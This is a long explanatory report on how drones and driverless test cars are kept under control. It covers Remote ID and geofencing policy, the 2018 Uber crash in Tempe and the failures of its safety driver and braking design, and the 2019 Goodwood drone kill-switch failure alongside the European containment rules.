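DJI and the FAA both point to Remote ID as the better answer. Under the American rule, a drone broadcasts a message at least once a second, by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, from take-off until it shuts down. The message contains:

- an identifier, which is either a serial number or a temporary session number
- the drone's position, height and velocity
- the position and height of the control station
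- the time, and whether the drone is in an emergency

Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module instead. The module transmits the take-off point because it cannot track the pilot's location. A drone with neither built-in broadcasting nor a module may fly only at sites the FAA has approved for such drones.

Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can read the message and see where the operator is standing, but the message does not include the operator's name. Only the FAA can match the identifier to its register, and it gives the result to police and security agencies on request.

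Even the register names only the person who registered the drone, and a friend, an employee or a thief may be flying it. Car number plates have the same weakness, which police deal with by stopping the car and seeing who is driving. With a drone, officers have to reach the broadcast control position before the pilot leaves, and ASSURE found that most flights lasted less than 35 minutes. Modules also weaken the link between a registration and a particular drone, because an owner can move one module between several drones.

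The identification messages that drones broadcast can also be forged. They are short radio transmissions in a published format, so anyone with a cheap transmitter can describe a drone that does not exist or copy the identifier of one that does. A digital signature would let a receiver check that a message came from the registered device. The technical standard has a place for a signature, but the American rule does not require one. Without it, police need a second source, such as a camera, radar or a bearing on the radio signal, before they can treat the broadcast as evidence of where a drone was. Forged messages can add false drones or blame somebody else, but they cannot hide a real drone. An operator who wants to hide one can more simply fly a drone that transmits nothing.

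The receivers' range is another limit. The company that supplied ASSURE's sensors estimates that they can receive a message from about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) away in built-up areas and 7 (13 km) in the countryside. If no receiver is within range, nobody sees or stores the message. The FAA had considered making drones report over the internet to a central service, which would have left a mission record of every flight. It dropped the idea because of public objections and technical problems.

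### Compliance and enforcement in the United States

The Remote ID rule took effect on 16 September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcing it for six months because broadcast modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for approved sites. In April 2025, only 40 per cent of registrations, about 347,000 of 871,000, listed Remote ID equipment. The share was 50 per cent for commercial and other non-recreational flying and 31 per cent for recreational flying. These figures leave out anyone who never registered. They also leave out recreational drones under 250 grams, including many of DJI's Mini models, because these do not need registration or Remote ID.

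ASSURE's researchers tried to match the flights they detected in controlled airspace to approvals in LAANC. They found no match for 81 per cent of flights at Columbus, Indiana, 68 per cent at Terre Haute and 47 per cent at Daytona Beach, Florida. Some of these flights surely had another kind of permission that LAANC does not record, but nobody, including a police officer watching the drone, could have told which ones from the broadcast.

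*Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the state, local and tribal police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was building a tool for looking up drone registrations but had no release date. By January 2026 the tool existed and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had an agreement to use it, but the Justice Department had chosen not to take part. DHS had expected to finish its own app for police by August 2025, but GAO still listed the related recommendation as open in 2026.

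The FAA rarely penalises drone pilots. According to FAA (2026), the agency issued fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations that took place between 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 it suspended or revoked the licences of eight remote pilots. The largest fine was for a flight near emergency aircraft at a wildfire in April 2023. In 2026 the FAA changed its policy to require its staff to take legal action when a flight endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions. The 18 fines look very few compared with the more than 100 sightings reported near airports each month, although many of those reports do not involve a drone.

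In September 2025 a judge sentenced the Los Angeles pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025).

### Europe and China

Under European law, as under American law, the pilot is responsible for staying out of restricted zones. National authorities publish maps of zones where drones need permission or may not fly at all. The EU's product rules require most classes of consumer drone to carry Remote ID and give geo-awareness warnings. They do not require the drone to block flight into a zone, which is why DJI could remove its geofencing locks in Europe first.

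Two compulsory national standards for civil drones took effect in China on 1 May 2026. The first requires a drone to be inoperable before activation and after deactivation, according to China Daily's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). It also requires buyers to register under their real names before activating a new drone, according to Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025). The second requires drones to transmit their identity, position, speed and status throughout the flight.

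New drones must report directly to a platform run by China's civil aviation authority, according to LexisNexis, so their transmissions do not depend on a police officer being nearby with a phone. Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones* notes that the standards also call for protection against tampering and storage of flight data. Drones already in use can meet part of the requirement with add-on modules during a transition that lasts until May 2029, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a paper China submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

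This closes two of the gaps in the American system, unregistered owners and missing receivers. It also gives the state a continuous record of where its citizens fly. Real-name activation still does not establish who is flying the drone at a given time, and a drone assembled from parts has no factory lock.

### Closing the sky over critical sites

In section 2209 of a 2016 aviation law, the US Congress told the FAA to set up a process for owners of power plants, prisons and similar sites to close the airspace above them. Two years later, Congress set deadlines of 31 March 2019 for a proposed rule and 31 May 2020 for a final one. The FAA missed both, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) recounts.

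The FAA finally published its proposal on 6 May 2026. It would let owners and operators in 16 sectors petition the FAA for a permanent restriction on drone flights over a site, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Certain operators, including some that fly under the FAA's commercial rules, could still use the airspace, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Public comment closed on 6 July 2026, and the restrictions cannot begin until the FAA issues a final rule.

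Such a restriction would mark an area on an official map. According to DroneXL (2026), it would not give a site owner any new power to detect or stop a drone. The owner would get a legal designation and could ask the police to concentrate on flights inside the restricted area. Since DJI's apps now display FAA data, their users would probably see a warning, and the drone would keep flying if they dismissed it.

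### Stopping the drone or finding the operator

A lock is most useful against people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. It works before any harm is done, without a police officer, receiver or court. If the lock had worked over Los Angeles, the Super Scooper would have kept dropping water. Identifying the pilot led to a sentence eight months later, which, however fair, did not help the people whose houses were burning that day.

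The best argument against locks is that they delay rescuers, a serious problem that calls for quicker unlocking. DJI could clear fire and police accounts in advance and limit hard locks to a short list of places where a few seconds of inattention can bring down an aircraft, such as runway approaches and active fire zones. The harder objection is that a private company would still decide who may use public airspace, in addition to any government approval. Only a regulator could settle that, by writing the list itself and requiring every manufacturer to follow it. Neither the FAA nor the EU has done so.

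For most other flights, identifying the operator is probably enough, provided that somebody can do it. The American system was not ready to take over when DJI removed its locks, because only 40 per cent of registrations had Remote ID, reception was patchy and the lookup tool reached federal agencies only recently. Neither locks nor Remote ID does much about a person who builds a drone from parts and leaves out the transmitter. A prison or power plant worried about such a drone needs equipment to detect it and legal authority to bring it down.

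## The safety driver and the Tempe crash, 2018

Companies testing driverless cars in ordinary traffic could not clear people out of the area where a car might crash, as operators of a test range can. Their main safeguard was a safety driver, an employee who sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took over when the software went wrong. The companies believed that an attentive safety driver made an unfinished driving system safe enough for public streets. In Arizona, a 2015 executive order required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary.

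Relying on a safety driver works only if the driver is watching and the software's mistakes leave enough time to correct them. Neither condition held on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

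### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. The car was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile (18 km) test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times. Herzberg was crossing N. Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., under street lights but away from any crosswalk. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

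| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 | 45 | New label: vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
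| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | New label: bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
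| About 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the driving system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

The radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but more than four seconds passed before the software predicted a collision. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept one classification long enough to detect that. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

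### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any emergency that needed harder braking than the software's normal limits allowed. During the pause, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The design did not allow hard braking merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

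A rough calculation suggests that if the software had braked immediately instead of pausing, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph (56 km/h) rather than 39 mph (63 km/h). The reduction is small because the car had only roughly 22 metres to go when the pause began, and the software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h).

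Uber also addressed the late prediction, which mattered more, by changing the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for people crossing mid-block. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers were testing the software on a crash they had already studied.

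The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the test system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system working, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

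Volvo had a stake in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's braking system on. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

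### The only stop left

With Volvo's automatic braking turned off and Uber's own braking restricted, only Vasquez could have stopped the car in time. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, watch the road and the software, and log unusual events on a tablet. She could take control at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob beside her. The knob was not a kill switch, because it only handed her the driving.

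The car gave Vasquez no useful warning. The software kept relabelling the same object but did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it sounded no alert before then. It then suppressed braking for a second, and its design provided no alert during that time. When the alert sounded, the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. A timely warning might well have worked, since Vasquez had taken control three seconds after an alert earlier in the trip, when the driving system was disengaging.

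The car would stop only if the safety driver acted, and nothing on board checked that she was ready to. An energise-to-trip circuit has a similar weakness, because it cannot trip if it loses power. The driving system would have disengaged if she had unbuckled her seat belt, but it did not respond when she looked away from the road.

The NTSB found that the safety driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, long enough to cover more than 500 metres at 45 mph. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, her employer's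 messages were part of the distraction, but she still was not watching the road.

The dashboard video is misleading, because investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much brighter than the recording. Herzberg is visible in the video for only about two seconds, which seems to support Vasquez's statement to police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph spotted a stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although the officer knew that somebody would be there. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

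### Who was in command

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of protection against inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

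Uber's test group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers knew this happened. Uber retrained nine of the operators and dismissed the other nine.

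During the same period Uber cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. It said a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two per car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too and had dropped the second person because the tests were going well.

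Prosecutors held only the operator criminally responsible. Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She also asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", according to Newsday. Her lawyer replied that with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

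Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Its officials defended switching off the Volvo brake for compatibility reasons, but acknowledged they had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog USA.

Vasquez had command authority in the narrow sense that she could overrule the software by touching the brake. But Uber decided whether Volvo's automatic braking was on, how long the software delayed braking and whether a colleague sat beside her, and those decisions limited what she could do in the few seconds available. The NTSB's list of causes reflects this division of authority better than the criminal case does. Uber's admission also supports it, because a company that misjudges how hard a job is cannot have equipped people properly to do it. Arizona had authority over the whole fleet. Its governor halted Uber's testing eight days after the crash,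 but the state had never required the company to apply for permission or explain how it would keep operators attentive.

### What takeover experiments measure

Vasquez's behaviour was extreme, but even people who respond promptly need time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from an alert or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results, with averages for individual sets ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the most urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. In direct comparisons, drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer than those without one.

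By these figures, an alert 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact would have come too late for most drivers. Even Volvo's warning at 2.5 seconds would have left a typical driver only a quarter of a second to slow down. A useful alert would have had to sound before the software could reliably identify what it was tracking, and such alerts would also sound for many harmless objects.

Experimenters usually give drivers much longer than that. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology were asked to take control 7 seconds before they would reach a collision. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study that analysed data from 37 participants, compared warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The participants did visual tasks while the car drove itself, and pressed a button on the steering wheel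 to take control.

A driver can press a button or grab the wheel by reflex before working out where the danger is or which way to steer, and takeover time is measured only up to that first action. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that immediate reactions, such as looking up and switching modes, depended mainly on how aware drivers were of the situation, while more deliberate responses were slower when drivers had little spare mental capacity. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Vasquez turned the wheel about one second after looking up, well under the laboratory average, but did not brake until after the impact.

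The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, because they have no takeover time to record. Participants also have good reason to expect a request to take over. The Delft drivers went through nine takeovers, each beginning 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

A safety driver may go weeks without needing to intervene, and often has to notice a problem without an alert. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems, including air traffic controllers and participants in simulated industrial control tasks. In these studies, people became less attentive as the automation proved reliable, an effect called automation complacency, and were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. A safety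 driver therefore becomes less likely to catch the remaining errors as the driving system improves.

### Do safety drivers catch errors?

A defender of safety drivers could object that Vasquez was not attentive, so her case is weak evidence about drivers who are. The NTSB's estimate supports this objection, since 2 to 4 seconds would probably have been enough for an attentive operator to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

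Uber's earlier record also gives the objection some support. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving. Yet Uber's car was the one that hit something in only two of the 37 crashes and incidents the company recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In one, the car struck a bent post, and in the other, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Operators probably prevented some collisions, but the software could also handle a jaywalker if it identified the person consistently, and other road users may have got out of the way.

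*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, cites a larger set of data covering 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers, and the review calculates an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Drivers can evidently take over quickly, but records of completed takeovers don't show how many errors drivers missed. The number of takeovers is also a poor measure of safety. California requires companies to report how often their test systems disengage, and critics cited by the NTSB warn that a company can lower its count by letting the software run closer to its limits.

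Training alone was not enough in Tempe. Vasquez had completed a three-week course, part of a programme that used motorised dummies to teach operators to scan for pedestrians, and had received an award for her performance at the end of 2017. The case for safety drivers is stronger when somebody also monitors them. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

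The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not report how many errors were caught or missed under the new arrangement. Uber had also restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Braking from that speed takes less than a third of the distance needed at 45 mph, so an operator who reacts late has a better chance of stopping in time.

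## The kill switch that failed at Goodwood, and the rules for containing drones, from 2019

In Tempe the brakes worked, but the person who could have used them was looking down. The following year, at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex, England, a drone pilot realised at once that he had lost control and a colleague beside him operated the kill switch, but the drone kept climbing.

The drone was an Airspeeder Mk II, a three-quarter-size prototype of an electric racing aircraft meant to carry a pilot. It had four rotors, was 3 metres long and weighed 95 kg. Its maker, the Australian company Alauda Racing, consisted of a chief executive, one permanent employee and several part-time university students. The drone carried no flight recorder, so Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the flight from video for its report, *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

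### Seven minutes in the air

On 4 July 2019 about 200 invited guests watched the demonstration, most of them from a roof terrace. A motoring festival with 35,000 visitors was under way about a mile to the north-east. About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command from the pilot. He told the maintenance controller, who tried the kill switch. It did not work, and the drone began to climb at about 2,000 feet (600 metres) a minute.

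Alauda had designed the drone to behave this way. When the control signal disappeared, the flight controller held the last throttle command and used its motion sensors to keep the drone level. This was meant to give the pilot time to regain the link, but the company had not quantified the risk. At Goodwood, the last throttle command was high enough to keep the drone climbing for more than four minutes. It reached about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), in airspace where airliners circle while waiting to land at Gatwick.

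When the battery ran down, the drone fell, flipped upside down and hit a wheat field at about 23 metres per second, 40 metres from occupied houses and 875 metres from where it had taken off. Nobody was hurt. The wind was light that day, but a stronger wind from the north-east could have carried the drone over Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people.

### The kill switch, part by part

Some of the design was sound. The kill switch had its own battery and radio, and it used a different frequency from the flight controls. Its weaknesses were in the parts and in how Alauda connected them.

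To use the switch, the pilot had to recognise that he had lost control and tell someone at a laptop, who then had to type a command. Alauda's written procedure added delay by having the pilot repeat the word "DARK" over the radio and try to regain the signal, for example by moving closer, before ordering "kill".

The laptop's transmitter was a bare circuit board hanging from a USB cable. It could send a command to the drone but could not receive a reply, so if the connection failed during the flight, the crew would find out only when they tried to use the kill switch.

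The drone's receiver was built on a prototyping board, which hobbyists use to try out circuits. It had loose jumper wires instead of printed connections, and the failure of any one wire would disable the switch. A specialist checked the electronics against IPC A-610, an industry standard for assembling circuit boards, and every assembly failed even the class for non-critical products. The faults included burnt insulation, misaligned components and a power connector that appeared to be the wrong way round.

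The receiver operated a relay in the power supply to the flight controller. The relay stayed closed, keeping the flight controller running, unless the kill command energised it. A flat battery or a broken wire in the kill switch therefore left the drone flying with no working kill switch. Alauda chose this energise-to-trip circuit so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring down a working drone. The AAIB preferred the reverse, in which losing the kill switch would cut the power. The drone would then have crashed, but onto ground that the crew was supposed to keep clear.

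Tim Williams, a consultant on electrical interference who used to fly from Goodwood, also favours the reverse wiring. But in *A perspective on the Alauda drone crash at Goodwood Festival of Speed*, Williams (2021) calls Alauda's choice understandable, since a momentary fault could otherwise have destroyed an expensive aircraft. The relay cut power to the flight controller but not to the motors, whose own controllers drew current from the main battery. The AAIB says the motors would have stopped when commands stopped arriving. Williams thinks the motor controllers might instead have carried on with their last instruction, though he calls this speculation.

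### Why the passed test proved little

The kill switch's only known failure was in flight. It worked when the crew tested it before take-off, and it worked every time investigators tested it after the crash, once they had reattached the relay and a battery lead that had come off the board.

A ground test before take-off showed that the laptop, radio and relay could work together at short range, but not that they would work further away or after a minute of vibration from four 32-inch propellers. Alauda did not know how strong that vibration would be, and it had mounted the circuit boards on Velcro with a foam lining. It had taken the electronics box from a second drone, which had lost power and landed hard the day before, and nobody inspected the circuit boards between that landing and this flight.

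The radio survey had a bigger gap, because the crew checked only the flight-control radio and never the kill switch. They took the electronics box out of the drone and walked it to the edges of the flight area while the pilot watched the signal strength, which never fell below four bars out of five. With the box outside the drone, they also could not tell whether the aluminium frame blocked the signal.

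The flight-control radio also had problems. Alauda had transmitted at 1 watt in Australia but at only 10 milliwatts at Goodwood. Williams calculates that a hundredfold cut in power reduces range tenfold, other things being equal. The radio's frequency, 915 MHz, was also just above a band in which mobile phones transmit at up to 2 watts. A survey on a quiet airfield might not reveal the interference from a terrace full of guests with phones. British rules did not allow aircraft to use that frequency.

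The AAIB never established why the drone lost contact, but it considered radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system likely. Its later *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2025) says the kill switch probably failed because it lost its signal. The switch could not report its condition, so it is unclear when it failed. It may have failed together with the flight controls or have been out of action for most of the flight.

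### What the regulator accepted

A drone of this weight needed an exemption from British air law, which the CAA granted on the strength of a safety case written by Alauda. Several of its statements were untrue, and one left out a vital fact:

| Alauda's statement | What the AAIB found |
|---|---|
| The drone had passed an airworthiness assessment by the Australian regulator | The Australian regulator had made no specific assessment of it |
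| Four motors gave "a large amount of built-in motor redundancy" | Nobody could control the drone if one propeller stopped |
| If the drone flew away, the crew could use its return-to-home function | It had no such function and no satellite navigation |
| Every spotter would have a kill switch | There was one kill switch |
| After losing its signal, the drone would gradually lose height and crash-land | This was correct, but Alauda left out that the descent would begin only when the battery ran out, after up to eight minutes |

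The safety case rated failure of the radio link as potentially catastrophic but "improbable", even without precautions. It listed the kill switch as one of the precautions, but did not cover what would happen if the switch failed too.

CAA staff, including an airworthiness specialist, discussed the lack of backup systems and the reliance on the kill switch, and the CAA told Alauda on 26 June that the flight posed a "high safety risk" to the public. It moved the take-off point, lowered the maximum height to 20 metres and set a speed limit of 11 metres per second. But the CAA team did not show the specialist the final documents. It had asked the Australian regulator about Alauda's claims, but after learning that it needed the company's permission to get an answer, it relied on what Alauda had told it.

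The CAA signed the exemption on 3 July, the day before the accident, without having met Alauda or inspected the drone. Two of its staff came to Goodwood hoping to see the preparations, but there was no time before the demonstration, so they watched with the guests. An inspection would have shown that the crew had only one kill switch and that the drone lacked the height and battery monitoring described in the safety case. The drone then reached an estimated 25 metres per second, more than twice the limit, and the pilot had no speed display.

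### Fifteen recommendations

The AAIB addressed one recommendation to Alauda, thirteen to the CAA and one to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The AAIB later judged the response adequate in eleven cases, partially adequate in three and not adequate in one. All fifteen recommendations are now closed.

The inadequate response concerned radio surveys. The AAIB wanted operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link to send their survey reports to the CAA, so that the CAA could check them before the flight. In May 2021 the CAA said it would require examples of surveys as part of the approval process. In December 2021 it said it was unlikely to accept a system like Alauda's, and would consider only those that fail safe or activate when they lose their link. A year later it said the law did not require operators to provide separate survey reports, and that its guidance advised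 them to keep records. The AAIB replied that this did not meet the recommendation, because nobody at the CAA had to review the surveys before flights began. The CAA's list of its responses, *RPAS*, records the result as "Not Adequate - Closed".

The December 2021 position would have been a better remedy than a survey, because a stop that activates when the link is lost remains safe even if the signal is worse than it was on the day of the survey. But the later guidance did not make that position a rule, so the survey matters a great deal.

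The AAIB asked for flight recorders, safety management systems and inspections of unfamiliar drones. The CAA gave a partial answer to each request, agreeing to encourage the measure or apply it according to risk. Requiring all three for every small camera drone would be excessive, but the CAA said it would inspect and test larger, custom-built drones like the Airspeeder.

The AAIB seems to have been lenient in accepting some of the answers it received. It asked both regulators for design and reliability standards for drones that could strike with more than 80 joules of energy, a threshold in European rules. The Airspeeder hit the ground with about 24,800 joules. EASA cited a set of new standards, the last published in July 2024, but they cover drones in the EU's lower-risk "open" category. EASA had said in 2021 that the Goodwood flight would belong in the higher-risk "specific" category.

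### Containment in SORA 2.5

For that category, European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The British version described earlier comes from the same international work. EASA adopted version 2.5 in a decision of 15 September 2025 but left the text for version 2.0 in force (EASA, 2025). Norway kept accepting applications under the old version until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), and its permissions last two years. Some drones there may therefore fly under the old assessment into 2028.

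EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) distinguishes flights that are in control from those that are not. A drone that strays into the contingency volume, the margin around its planned flight area, still counts as in control if the crew can bring it back or land it safely. If it reaches the outer edge of that margin, the crew must start emergency procedures, and the flight should end within the ground risk buffer. Loss of control also covers any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The AAIB likewise said that only "providence" kept the Goodwood drone from hitting the houses.

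SORA then gives the operation a level from I to VI. A higher level reflects a more dangerous setting and allows fewer losses of control. A separate step sets the required containment at low, medium or high, depending on the drone, the SORA level, the population around the buffer and whether crowds will gather outdoors within a kilometre of the operational volume.

Each containment level depends on how well the protection should work and how strong the evidence for it is, and the weaker of the two sets the level. For low assurance, the applicant only declares that the protection is good enough. For medium, they normally supply evidence, and for high, the authority or a body it appoints verifies the claim. By this measure the Goodwood kill switch could have rated no better than low, because the CAA had only Alauda's claims about it.

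### No single failure

EASA's technical requirement for containment is Light-UAS.2511. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) quotes the rule and gives manufacturers a fairly simple way to meet it. No probable failure may take the drone outside its operational volume. Where the surrounding area is much riskier, three further conditions apply:

- The probability of leaving the operational volume must be acceptable for the risk outside.
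- No single failure, on the drone or in any outside system it uses, may take it beyond the ground risk buffer.
- If an error in software or onboard electronics could directly take it beyond the buffer, the developer must have followed a standard that EASA accepts.

A manufacturer can meet the last two conditions by fitting a flight termination system that is separate from the flight controls. It needs its own receiver and its own trigger on the ground, and it should use a different frequency band. If it acts automatically, it must not get its position data from the system used for normal flight. Unlike the American test-range standard RCC 319, EASA lets it share the drone's power supply, reasoning that a drone without power crashes inside the area anyway. But a faulty voltage must not disable both systems while the drone can still fly away.

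The Goodwood kill switch had a separate receiver, trigger and frequency, so its design would have met much of this list. But it would have failed EASA's requirement that the pilot be able to tell when the termination system is unavailable. EASA also wants the system to have been activated in flight at the maximum operating distance, and Alauda presented no evidence that it had done this.

Several manufacturers and industry groups objected to parts of the draft and asked whether a drone could qualify without a separate device if its built-in systems could survive any single failure. EASA replied that such a design could meet the rule, but that proving it would take more than the simple declaration this document was meant to support. The French company Azur Drones described another way to end a flight, in which the pilot brakes the rotors by moving the control sticks in a set combination. That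 command travels over the normal control link, so it would not have worked at Goodwood.

### How wide the buffer must be

EASA calculates the width of the ground risk buffer in two parts. The first is how far the drone travels while the crew and equipment react, and EASA suggests allowing 3 seconds for this reaction. The second is how far the drone travels after the termination system acts.

The multicopter in the earlier example, moving at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, lands about 68 metres further on after its motors stop. Three seconds of reaction time add 45 metres, so the buffer must be 113 metres wide. Other ways of coming down need much more space:

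| Descent from 100 m | Distance after the stop | Buffer with 3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Multicopter falls freely | 68 m | 113 m |
| Parachute, sinking at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind | 220 m | 265 m |
| Fixed-wing drone glides at 9 degrees | 631 m | 676 m |

The parachute figure includes the extra 10 per cent that EASA adds for the drone's speed when the parachute opens. A parachute softens the impact but more than doubles the buffer in this example, because the drone drifts in the wind for longer.

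The calculation for Goodwood allowed for no reaction time. It had an Airspeeder falling from 20 metres at 11 metres per second, which would carry it 22 metres. The safety zone was 45 metres wide, and the guests' terrace was 30 metres beyond it. Adding 3 seconds for reaction raises the distance to 55 metres, which is outside the safety zone but short of the terrace. At 25 metres per second, the highest speed the drone reached, it would travel about 125 metres. Even with a working kill switch, the drone could therefore have fallen on the guests if it had been flying towards them at that speed from the edge of the display area.

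### When both systems fail together

A separate termination system makes an escape less likely because the drone escapes only if it loses control and the system also fails. If a drone loses control once in 100 flight hours and the system fails 1 time in 100, the drone escapes once in 10,000 hours. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated and that every loss of control would lead to an escape without the system.

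The same fault could cause a loss of control and disable the stop. For example, vibration might shake both receivers loose, or the frame might block both antennas. If this happens in one loss of control in twenty, the probability of escape for each loss of control rises from 0.01 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06.

| Losses of control that also disable the stop | Other failures of the stop | One escape in |
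|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | about 1,700 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | about 6,700 hours |

Making the shared failures ten times rarer recovers most of the loss, but a stop that is ten times more reliable barely helps while those failures remain. A designer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a second mounting place for the receiver than from a better receiver.

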